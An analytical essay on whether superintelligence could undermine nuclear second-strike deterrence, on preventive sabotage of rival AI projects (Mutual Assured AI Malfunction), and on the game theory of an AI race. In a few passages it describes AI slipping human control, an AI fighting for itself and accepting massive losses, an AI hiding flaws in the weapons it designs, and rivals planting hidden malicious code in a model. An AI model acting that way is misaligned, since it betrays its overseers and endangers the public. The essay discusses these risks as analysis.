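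The historical record so far supports Geist. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the surface of the Earth. That period has ended, and Russia and China still rely on mobile launchers.

Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. He describes "fog-of-war machines", which, according to Insight Turkey's review of the book, are deception systems that combine methods such as deepfakes, false signals and radar tricks. Lin adds that the defender can test its countermeasures on its own forces, which it knows better than the attacker does. The attacker has to plan without knowing which countermeasures it will meet.

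Fearon makes a similar argument about testing. A disarming strike consists of thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse them all together. AI can learn to run a national air traffic system because the system operates every day, but a nuclear war would happen once. Simulations would depend on assumptions that nobody could check. The argument is more convincing about destroying weapons than about finding them, since an attacker could practise tracking real launchers and submarines for years without firing at anything.

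He also points out that a defender can avoid being predicted by choosing at random, as in Weisiger's example of rock-paper-scissors. A government could pick the routes of its mobile launchers by flipping a coin, though this wouldn't hide them from satellites that watched them continuously.

Fearon's broadest objection is that arguments about superintelligence resemble Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If someone suggests that AI could hack a country's nuclear command system, he answers that the country can disconnect it. If they then suggest that AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system, he has no answer, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five most serious problems. If AI can provide a perfect missile defence, he answers that the rival can smuggle its bombs in. He says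 only that it "would really be something" if AI could also detect all smuggling.

If people may assume that a superintelligence would have any power physics allows, he argues, no policy could protect against it. The only rational response would be to destroy all AI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

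The objection that proponents make up convenient rules works well against Aschenbrenner's suggestion that superintelligence might remotely deactivate every nuclear weapon, because he doesn't explain how it would do so. It doesn't work against Pimpale, who relies on satellites, drones and interceptors that engineers already know how to build in some form. Sceptics also make up a convenient rule if they assume that the defender will always find a countermeasure in time.

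### Months against years

Most of the disagreement is about timing. Pimpale accepts that a country can nearly always restore its deterrent if it has enough time and money, but he expects a country with much weaker AI to run short of both. He estimates that once the leader had a sufficient lead in AI, it would need two to five years to build the satellites, interceptors and more accurate missiles for a disarming strike. The rival would be building countermeasures throughout, but the leader would design its answers to them faster.

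*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* attributes past nuclear stability to the fact that long-range missiles, multiple warheads and other new weapons arrived slowly enough for rivals to adapt. If America had suddenly acquired modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union depended on bombers and had no nuclear submarines in service, it would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviets could diversify their forces. Superintelligence could create a similar situation by producing years or decades of military research before a rival could adapt.

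On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy accepted that this could happen if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. A deterrent that used to be secure would then be vulnerable for a time. The US Navy had something like this advantage between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter and to change how it used them. But Winter-Levy thinks the US never became good enough at tracking them to carry out a disarming strike.

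He thinks the window might be hardest to notice if the breakthrough were only in software. A country that suddenly became much better at analysing the intelligence it already collected would look the same from outside, so its rival might not know that its own launchers were exposed. Filling the ocean with sensors or the sky with interceptors would be obvious and give the rival years to respond.

A software breakthrough could come quickly and secretly, but the attacker would still have only its existing missiles and hardly any missile defence, so its first strike would have to be almost perfect. The attacker would have more room for error only after building more missiles and defences, which takes years and gives warning. Aschenbrenner's scenario of a lead of only months relies on a software breakthrough, plus some drones.

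Pimpale's timetable also implies that a short lead isn't enough. If China stayed about seven months behind, as he estimates it is now, it would have equally good AI for most of the time America spent building. Pimpale thinks the lead might grow, but his argument supports only the claim that a lead of several years could be dangerous.

Secrecy would help the leader, but a country that prepares in secret can't use its new power to extract concessions, so it gains nothing unless it attacks. Preparing openly might make the rival give in without a war, but it also gives the rival time to adapt. Pimpale discusses both approaches and expects the leader's faster research to help it overcome new countermeasures if it builds openly.

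*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes the danger seriously but concludes that it varies by country. America probably couldn't disarm China, even after winning the race to AGI, because China could use its own AI industry to strengthen its forces. Each improvement would give China time to make the next. Russia has almost no ability to compete in AI, so its economy and armed forces would eventually become obsolete. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm or dominate because they have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them.

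The conclusion about China matters most for the race, and it comes from a writer who expects any country without good AI to lose its nuclear deterrent. A country in China's position would have to stay close enough in AI to keep repairing its deterrent, which is much easier than finishing first.

### What a leader would risk

People who agreed about the technology and the timetable could still disagree about whether a leader would use it. Lalwani imagines someone telling the American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and then order a launch of hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief.

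The summary of the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026) concludes that most leaders would hold back from a first strike even if it were 95% effective, because the surviving 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could do enormous damage. China has roughly 600 warheads, so 5% would be about 30. Even if missile defences stopped nine out of ten of those, three would get through on average.

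"95% effective" could also mean a 95% chance of destroying the rival's entire nuclear arsenal. In the earlier calculation, which used invented figures, a state bent on conquest would accept about a 5% chance of nuclear war, so this would be a borderline case. In practice the president couldn't tell whether the chance of success was 95% or 80%, because nobody could have tested the operation.

Winter-Levy thinks fear would restrain leaders, because they know what a nuclear war would look like but have only a vague idea of what life would be like if a rival won the race to AGI. This argument depends on leaders not believing Aschenbrenner. A president convinced that losing the race meant permanent subjugation would have much more to gain from a strike, and might accept a risk that Winter-Levy considers absurd.

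Pimpale expects technology to weaken another restraint on a nuclear strike, the number of people it would kill. Cold War missiles were inaccurate, so they carried very powerful warheads, and even a perfect strike would probably have killed tens of millions through fallout. He estimates that more accurate missiles with much smaller warheads could reduce the deaths to tens of thousands, which he considers within the range of wars that countries are willing to start. However, his estimate counts only deaths in the country under attack. If a few of that country's weapons survived, the attacker could lose millions of its own people.

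He also argues that the leading country might never need to attack, because the ability to win almost any war would give it enormous bargaining power. But that power depends on what the rival believes. A government that thinks the American president would never attack with a 95% chance of success has less reason to give in. If it thought the president would take that risk, it might strike first.

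An AI might care even less about losses than a dictator would. In the comments on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, one reader observed that an AI fighting for itself might accept the destruction of 99% of its own side, since it could rebuild from backups. The author agreed and replied that the less an actor cares about present losses, the smaller the technological lead it needs to attack. The author also worries that automation will make governments more reckless in a crisis, because they will depend less on the civilians they put at risk.

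## How rivals respond if they expect to be dominated

An American president who was told that superintelligence could disarm China would have to decide whether to believe it. China's leaders would face a similar decision, probably earlier, and would act on what they believed even if it was false. If they concluded that an American laboratory was a year away from giving Washington control over them, they could wait and hope they were wrong, or they could try to stop the laboratory.

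Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that what leaders expect from AGI matters more for stability than how fast it is actually approaching. He thinks the most likely path from the AI race to war is a preventive attack, in which a state tries to stop or slow a rival's progress before it becomes too strong. The attacker could target laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, the models themselves or the people who build them.

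Governments have considered such attacks before. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. The United States never attacked, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

A simple formula shows how strongly a rival would have to believe in the danger. Suppose it sees a probability $q$ that it will be dominated if it does nothing, and values that loss at $L$. An attack would prevent the loss with probability $s$, and would cost the rival $c$ on average, including retaliation and the risk of war. Attacking is better than doing nothing if

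$$s\,q\,L > c, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{c}{sL}$$

The figures below are invented, with $L$ set at 100.

| Attack | Chance it works ($s$) | Average cost to the attacker ($c$) | Belief needed ($q$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 20% | 1 | 5% |
| Open cyberattack | 40% | 8 | 20% |
| Missile strike on data centres | 80% | 40 | 50% |

With these figures, a government that gave the premise only a one-in-ten chance of being true would have reason to try covert sabotage, but not to launch missiles. Attacks are also hard to prevent by protecting the target when the attacker has little to lose. Mueller notes that a state with almost nothing to lose by attacking may try it even with a tiny chance of success.

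### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, turned this idea into a theory of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They predict that if any state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it is finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

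Rivals would have two reasons to attack a state developing superintelligence. The state could use it against them, or it could lose control of it and endanger everyone. A government that did not believe superintelligence would give a decisive advantage might still attack because it feared a loss of control.

Rivals begin with espionage. Hendrycks and colleagues think an unknown flaw in iPhones or in the messaging app Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A rival that found a project it considered too dangerous could threaten to disable it, which might persuade the leader to hold back or accept inspections.

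If the threat failed, the rival would probably start with covert attacks. An insider could tamper with training data, or hackers could make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim might blame bad luck. The rival could then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, fire missiles at the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that missiles would be necessary.

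They think this is already roughly the situation between the AI powers, because attacking is so much easier than defending. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. They also criticise the proposal for an American Manhattan Project, because satellites would easily spot a secret compound in the desert and many of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals.

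Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this standoff safer. The governments would agree on what each level of attack means, so that neither side mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences. Inspectors, which could be AI systems, would report only whether a site was developing a dangerous new model. The standoff would delay superintelligence while the two sides worked out how to check on each other.

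The theory rests on the same premise as Aschenbrenner's argument, that superintelligence could give a decisive advantage, but reaches almost the opposite conclusion. If winning the race would let America dominate China, China has a strong reason to stop America from winning. A sprint could then end in a sabotaged training run or a war.

### How likely China is to attack

Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the theory into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He works for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Each estimate assumes that the previous claims are true:

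1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. China will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months (60%).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the theory describes what will happen. The estimates are personal judgements, and lowering or raising each by ten percentage points would change the result to 15% or 39%. They also imply a 42% chance that China attacks with real effect, and a 17% chance that it does so and America refuses to back down. For anyone who takes these estimates seriously, the 17% chance is probably at least as worrying as the 25% chance.

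On the first claim, Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI closely, since American labs are unlikely to be secure enough to prevent it. But stealing documents is easier than predicting the effects of a technology that nobody has used. He also thinks influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

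China would have less to fear if it trusted its nuclear deterrent to survive. If it expected to lose that deterrent in three years, it would have a reason to act sooner, while the deterrent could still discourage American retaliation.

The second claim is doubtful if China thinks it can catch up quickly. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let America reach AGI first, expecting to make better use of it themselves. They would then want to spy on the American laboratories, and disabling the laboratories would leave them less to copy. However, delaying America by six months would be very valuable to a country about seven months behind, if it could keep advancing without American help.

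America could promise not to use a decisive advantage to overthrow the Chinese government. Delaney doubts that China would believe this, because nothing could hold America to the promise once it had the advantage. He suggests that America could design its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that restriction. He admits that Washington may not want to restrict itself that much.

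As for the third claim, most Americans would presumably care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world. China could make a deal easier for Washington to accept by slowing its own AI programme too. But American hawks might see any concession as weakness, and officials might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that it didn't act on.

### Seeing a project, reaching it and avoiding a war

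A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or training a dangerous model. A rival would have to rely on spies, and the security measures that prevent theft of a model's weights would also keep out many of them. Delaney therefore suggests that people who prefer mutual deterrence to a race might want laboratories not to adopt the highest level of security. This conflicts with Aschenbrenner's view that securing the laboratories should come before anything else.

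It is also unclear what should trigger an attack, because AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is a single event. When OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks between March and October 2026, there was no obvious month in which a worried rival should have acted. The leader could keep adding computing power in steps too small to provoke anyone.

Delaney replies that an unclear threshold can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. He adds that a rival could start with small attacks to show what it won't tolerate. This works only if the victim knows that someone attacked it, because sabotage that looks like bad luck may delay a project, but the victim won't see it as a warning to stop.

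Writers disagree about how easy American AI would be to disable. Delaney thinks the computing power behind it is concentrated enough to sabotage fairly easily. Mueller thinks the industry is so large and varied that crippling it by force would take much more than a few small strikes. Both could be right, because ruining one company's training run is much easier than stopping the whole industry. The leading American laboratories are only about two months apart, so China would gain little by disabling one of them.

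America might also move training underground or spread it over many sites. That would take time and money, and China could use the time to catch up. After training, America could keep copies of the weights in many places. Destroying data centres would then reduce the number of instances America could run, but wouldn't destroy the model.

Sabotage may only delay a rival's AI program. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert attacks on AI to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and went on enriching uranium. A cheaper option might have a longer effect. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden malicious code into an American model, or merely claim to have done so. American commanders might then be afraid to use their own AI in war.

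The risk of war increases with the severity of the attack. Governments already hack each other regularly, but a missile strike on another nuclear power's data centres would be extraordinary. America would also struggle to find a suitable response. If it threatened only to destroy Chinese data centres in return, a China that was losing the race might gladly accept the exchange. Deterring the attack would require a worse threat, which would make escalation more likely.

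Mueller nevertheless expects major wars to remain the easiest to deter, because everyone can see how much damage they would do. He worries more that leaders will think a small or secret attack is safe, and that it will then escalate.

He describes three ways to discourage a preventive attack: protect the target, threaten retaliation, or reassure the rival so that it prefers the status quo. These can conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues would leave data centres exposed because this reassures rivals, but the same exposure makes an attack more likely to succeed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces, whoever reaches AGI first. They believe the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover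 advantage drives the all-out race.

### Whether a quick arrival would be safer

In another chapter of the collection, Sarah Kreps says she thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. She starts from what the political scientist Robert Jervis called the security dilemma. When one state arms to protect itself, its rival can't tell whether the weapons are for defence or attack, so it assumes the worst and arms as well. Between 1945 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

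AI could be worse in this respect, because progress lies in code and data that outsiders can't count the way they count missiles. Kreps argues that the longer this uncertainty lasts, the more chances governments have to misjudge each other. A quick and fairly open move to AGI could therefore be safer than a slow one. She also hopes AGI would help governments predict how their opponents would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

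Kreps's argument works only if governments can follow one another's progress, for instance through published test results and estimates of computing power. A state that believed a short lead would be decisive would have good reason to hide this information. She acknowledges that China, for example, might prefer secrecy.

If America reached superintelligence alone, getting there quickly would also do little to reassure China. China would know who was ahead, but it would have lost if superintelligence gave America a decisive advantage. If China saw this coming, it would have less time to check its fears and might attack on weaker evidence. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety to gain an advantage.

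The two views also assume different timelines. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a very long period of uncertainty. Brundage expects that by the end of 2027, computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is roughly right, the uncertain period will be short even if no one tries to shorten it.

### The "Day After AGI" exercises

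RAND has run simulated crises to see how people would respond to news about AGI. RAND explains in a report on the series that players take the roles of senior officials on the National Security Council's Principals Committee and recommend what the president should do. According to Rich Girven of RAND, policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders played nine scenarios over 52 two-hour sessions. They spent more than 1,400 player-hours in total, which works out at 13 or 14 people per session.

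*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company wanted direct government support because it believed its system had reached AGI.

Players who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. They also took more seriously options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China harder to control. Players who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. Many wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a first-mover advantage would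 last.

These sessions are some of the few direct observations of how the premise affects policy advice, but they don't prove that belief in it causes aggression, because people who already favour a hard line on China may find the premise more convincing. The players also represented the American government, so their choices are weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would react.

### Whether China accepts the premise

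In November 2026, days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* discussed the possibility of an intelligence explosion. It warned that AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

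The article shows that the idea of an intelligence explosion has reached a journal that Party officials read. It may represent only the journal's view, and it didn't call for AI development to slow down. Some Chinese readers take the term it used, *zhineng baofa*, to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The fear the article describes also differs from the fear of American domination. Someone who expects superintelligence to escape human control has a reason to want everyone, including China, to stop, but no particular reason to think the first country to build it would win.

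In January, the *People's Daily* published *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a conversation about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence (Peng and Zeng, 2026). Peng Fei is a commentator for the paper, and Zeng Yi runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. Their conversation is evidence that the idea has been public in China for some time, but not that Chinese leaders have based a strategy on it.

Chinese laboratories talk more openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, considers recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI but warns that it could make human oversight harder. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have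 come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

These statements are good evidence of what the companies hope to build but weaker evidence about the state, because companies that need investors, customers and staff have reason to sound ambitious. Mueller makes the same point about American companies, which influence beliefs about AGI more than their government does.

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. He said they want to use AI throughout the economy, and that China is racing to make models more efficient, get more people using them, and put AI into robots, vehicles and other machines. The government's plans concentrate on manufacturing, health care, education and public services.

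Spending is consistent with this. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Even the $200 billion programme that alarmed RAND's players would be less than a third of those four companies' total.

However, a country that badly wanted superintelligence but couldn't get enough chips might behave in much the same way. It would have to make its models more efficient, and it would try to produce its own chips. Chan himself attributes China's approach partly to shortages of computing power and capital, and compares its effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry to the Manhattan Project. That effort would make sense whether or not Beijing expected the first superintelligence to be decisive.

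Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models. A government convinced that a few months' lead would be decisive would probably be reluctant to allow this. But while America is ahead, publishing gives the leading American laboratories little they don't already have. If China took the lead and its companies suddenly stopped publishing their best models, that would be stronger evidence that the government had changed its mind.

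Some Chinese scholars doubt that AI will transform the economy soon. Jiang Yuhao argued in a policy journal that huge investment in AI has not made industries outside the technology sector much more productive, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The article shows that Chinese experts can publicly question whether AI will have this effect, though one scholar can't speak for the leadership.

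Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. That seems the best reading of the public evidence, and it agrees with Chan's testimony. But neither the evidence nor the testimony can rule out a secret programme or show what China would do if America seemed about to win. Their judgement weakens the case for an American race. It also suggests that China is not about to attack American laboratories, which makes MAIM a poor description of the present.

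American behaviour could change this. Mueller advises a country leading the race not to exaggerate AGI's military potential to a nervous rival. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the new term. Two months later, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of the meeting gives few further details.

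## Whether a decisive prize makes racing rational

Suppose the first state with superintelligence could dominate all the others, including nuclear powers, whether or not Chinese leaders believe this. America would then have a strong reason to try to be first. But racing raises the chance that nobody controls the superintelligence, and it may lead China to speed up. So a decisive prize isn't enough to show that America should race.

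### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a state a decisive strategic advantage, and conclude that this makes racing to build it self-defeating. They also assume that governments understand what superintelligence could do and care most about their own survival. They argue that these assumptions, which are used to justify a race, also imply three dangers that a state would have to overcome to win it.

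The first is war, because rivals who expect to be dominated have a reason to sabotage or attack the project. America could avoid this if its rivals didn't grasp what superintelligence meant, but then they wouldn't be racing and America wouldn't need to race either. It could try to hide the project, but that would be very hard at that scale. Or its rivals might hold off from attacking because they still hoped to win, but then they would be close behind and America would have no time to spare for safety.

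The second danger is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer constrain what the AI does. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is overall, but they argue that the premise makes it both worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat China's armed forces could probably defeat America's too. To be decisive, it would also have to be far ahead of every other country's AI, which suggests that it improved extremely fast. Its developers would then have had little time to invent new methods of control, and the methods that worked on weaker systems might fail.

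The argument about severity is a little weaker for an AI that only designs weapons, since people would still have to build and operate them. But a system that designed most of an army's weapons could presumably hide flaws in them.

The third danger is that a coup in America would become much easier. Whoever controlled the superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over China. Racing makes this worse because the project would have to move quickly and in secret, with little public oversight. This is a problem for anyone who wants America to race in order to protect democracy. The danger of a coup would worry China's leaders less, since they already face few checks on their power.

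Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, focus more on how racing affects safety research. Much of that research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, and finding a problem helps only if the developer can stop, which a developer in a race may be unable to do. Racing also leaves less time for research. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of models before a more capable one arrives.

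They also doubt that an intelligence explosion would give one state an unbeatable lead, a premise Katzke and Futerman grant throughout. An explosion makes loss of control more likely, and a state that has lost control of its AI has no advantage.

Rendall and colleagues are less worried about preventive war. They think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine China or America attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, at least until an intelligence explosion is plainly under way. The same disbelief could make governments careless about losing control. If Rendall and colleagues are right, the case against racing depends less on the risk of war and more on the other two dangers.

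*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists seven things an American national project would have to do: keep its lead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid a war, overcome technical limits, keep control of its AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent a power grab at home. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long expected loss of control by default, so their pessimism is no surprise. But even an optimist who gave each of the seven a 90% chance of success, independently of the others, would get a 48% chance of succeeding at all of them.

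### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Advocates of racing usually picture a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. In the table, the first number in each cell is America's payoff and the second is China's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
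| America races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, America gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, America gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So America should race even if it trusts China completely.

Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of racing turn the race into a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. A state that races alone may win, but it could also lose its democracy or control of its AI, so it would rather that nobody raced. Only the payoff for racing alone has to change, from 4 to 2.

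| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| America races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

America's best choice now depends on what it expects China to do. If $q$ is the probability that China holds back, America can expect $3q$ from holding back and $2q + (1-q) = 1 + q$ from racing. It should hold back if

$$3q > 1 + q, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{1}{2}$$

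More generally, the threshold is $b/(a+b)$, where $a$ is what a state gains by holding back when its rival does too, and $b$ is what it loses by holding back when its rival races. Both are 1 in this table. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the payoff for mutual restraint is 10 and the other payoffs stay the same, so $a$ is 8 and the threshold falls to one ninth. They conclude that a state could hold back even when far from certain that its rival would.

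But the premise also raises $b$. If coming second means permanent subjugation, the payoff for being outrun might be −7 instead of 0. With the other payoffs as in the table, $b$ is then 8, and America should hold back only if $q$ is above eight ninths. Katzke and Futerman's low threshold relies on mutual racing being almost as bad as being outrun. Someone who thinks America would probably survive a race needs much more trust in China to justify holding back.

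Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma in three steps. They first lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead may not be decisive. After these two steps, racing is still never worse than holding back. If the rival holds back, both choices yield 3, and if the rival races, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. Only the third step, raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, produces the trust dilemma. They ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs and not the exact numbers, but this step changes the order by putting mutual restraint above racing alone.

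They could have reached the same result more directly. They factor in the danger of losing control when both states race, but not when only one does. A state racing alone would be under less pressure, but it would still run some of the same risk if it rushed at all. Whether that risk outweighs the prize determines which of the two games America and China are playing.

### A model with four variables

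Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when the danger would be large enough. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or to pause. Four variables affect the choice:

- the capability gap between the leader and the follower;
- the winner's advantage $W$, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all);
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence;
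- technological uncertainty $\sigma$, which makes the outcome less predictable.

A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth $1-W$, which is 0 if the loser is completely subordinated ($W=1$). A catastrophe is worth minus the cost for both states. A state that pauses has a safety level $s$ of 1, so it never causes a catastrophe if it wins. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so it has a 15% risk of causing a catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base that risk on surveys of AI researchers.

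Racing makes a state more likely to win. If two equally capable states both pause, each has a 50% chance. With $\sigma$ at 0.1, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82%.

If $P$ is a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, it will pause alongside a rival that pauses when

$$\text{cost} \geq \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)(1-P) - 1$$

It will pause even if its rival races when

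$$\text{cost} \geq \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{(1-s)/\sigma}-1\right)(1-P) - 1$$

The table applies these conditions to a winner-take-all contest ($W = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$).

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Both racing and both pausing are stable | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Cost below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
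| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

The third column shows the trust dilemma. For equal rivals, it begins when the drop from subordination to catastrophe is 1.6 times as large as the drop from victory to subordination. Anyone who thinks human extinction is far worse than foreign rule would accept a ratio at least that high. A government that considers the two equally bad has a ratio of 0 and would race.

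A weaker premise makes pausing easier. If $W$ falls from 1 to 0.7, the cost at which equal rivals can both pause falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling $\sigma$ has about the same effect, because speeding up helps less when luck matters more.

The model makes pausing look both better and worse than it would be. It looks better because a state that pauses runs no risk. It looks worse because one side always wins, even if both pause, so the "pause" is really a very careful race in which each of two equal rivals still has a 50% chance of subordination. A moratorium that left both countries independent would be more attractive, if it held.

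Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly recognise how bad it would be to lose control. They cite open letters, polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, say that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned, meaning that it would do what its makers intended. The conditions for a pause could therefore hold without the American government acting on them. The agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the philosopher Leonard Dung co-wrote *Against racing to AGI* and both 2026 papers.

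### How likely the premise has to be

The games so far take the premise as given. Now suppose that a government thinks the first superintelligence would be decisive with probability $p$. Racing pays if

$$p\,r\,D > c\,K$$

where $r$ is how much racing cuts the chance that a rival comes first, $D$ is the loss from being dominated, $c$ is how much racing adds to the chance of catastrophe, and $K$ is the cost of that catastrophe. The left side is the domination that racing can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the damage it can be expected to cause.

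In an invented example, racing cuts the chance of a Chinese victory from 50% to 10%, so $r$ is 0.4, while $D$ is 100, $c$ is 0.1 and $K$ is 150. Racing is then rational if $40p$ is more than 15, which requires $p$ to be above 0.375. If $c$ is 0.3 instead, the right side rises to 45, and racing is not rational even if the premise is certain ($p = 1$).

| Added chance of catastrophe ($c$) | $p$ needed if $K = 100$ | $p$ needed if $K = 150$ | $p$ needed if $K = 1{,}000$ |
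|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 7.5% | 50% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 19% | Racing never pays |
| 10% | 25% | 37.5% | Racing never pays |
| 20% | 50% | 75% | Racing never pays |
| 30% | 75% | Racing never pays | Racing never pays |

$r$ can matter as much as $p$. Racing can't reduce the chance of a Chinese victory by more than the original chance. If China had only a 10% chance of coming first, $r$ could be at most 0.1, and with $c$ at 0.1 and $K$ at 150, racing would never be worthwhile. If China had a 50% chance but sped up in response to American racing, $r$ might be 0.2 instead of 0.4, and $p$ would have to be above 75% for racing to be worthwhile.

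The domestic danger that Katzke and Futerman describe also raises the threshold. Suppose that, if superintelligence is decisive, racing adds a 10% chance that an American faction uses it to seize power, and that this would be as bad as Chinese domination. The benefit of racing then falls from $40p$ to $30p$, and $p$ has to be above 50% for racing to be worthwhile.

Katzke and Futerman give an example that favors racing. America is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that, if it holds off, China will build superintelligence and then either lose control of it or dominate America. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build, because 10% is less than 20%. They answer that both countries would still prefer that nobody built it, so America should hold off if it can expect China to do the same.

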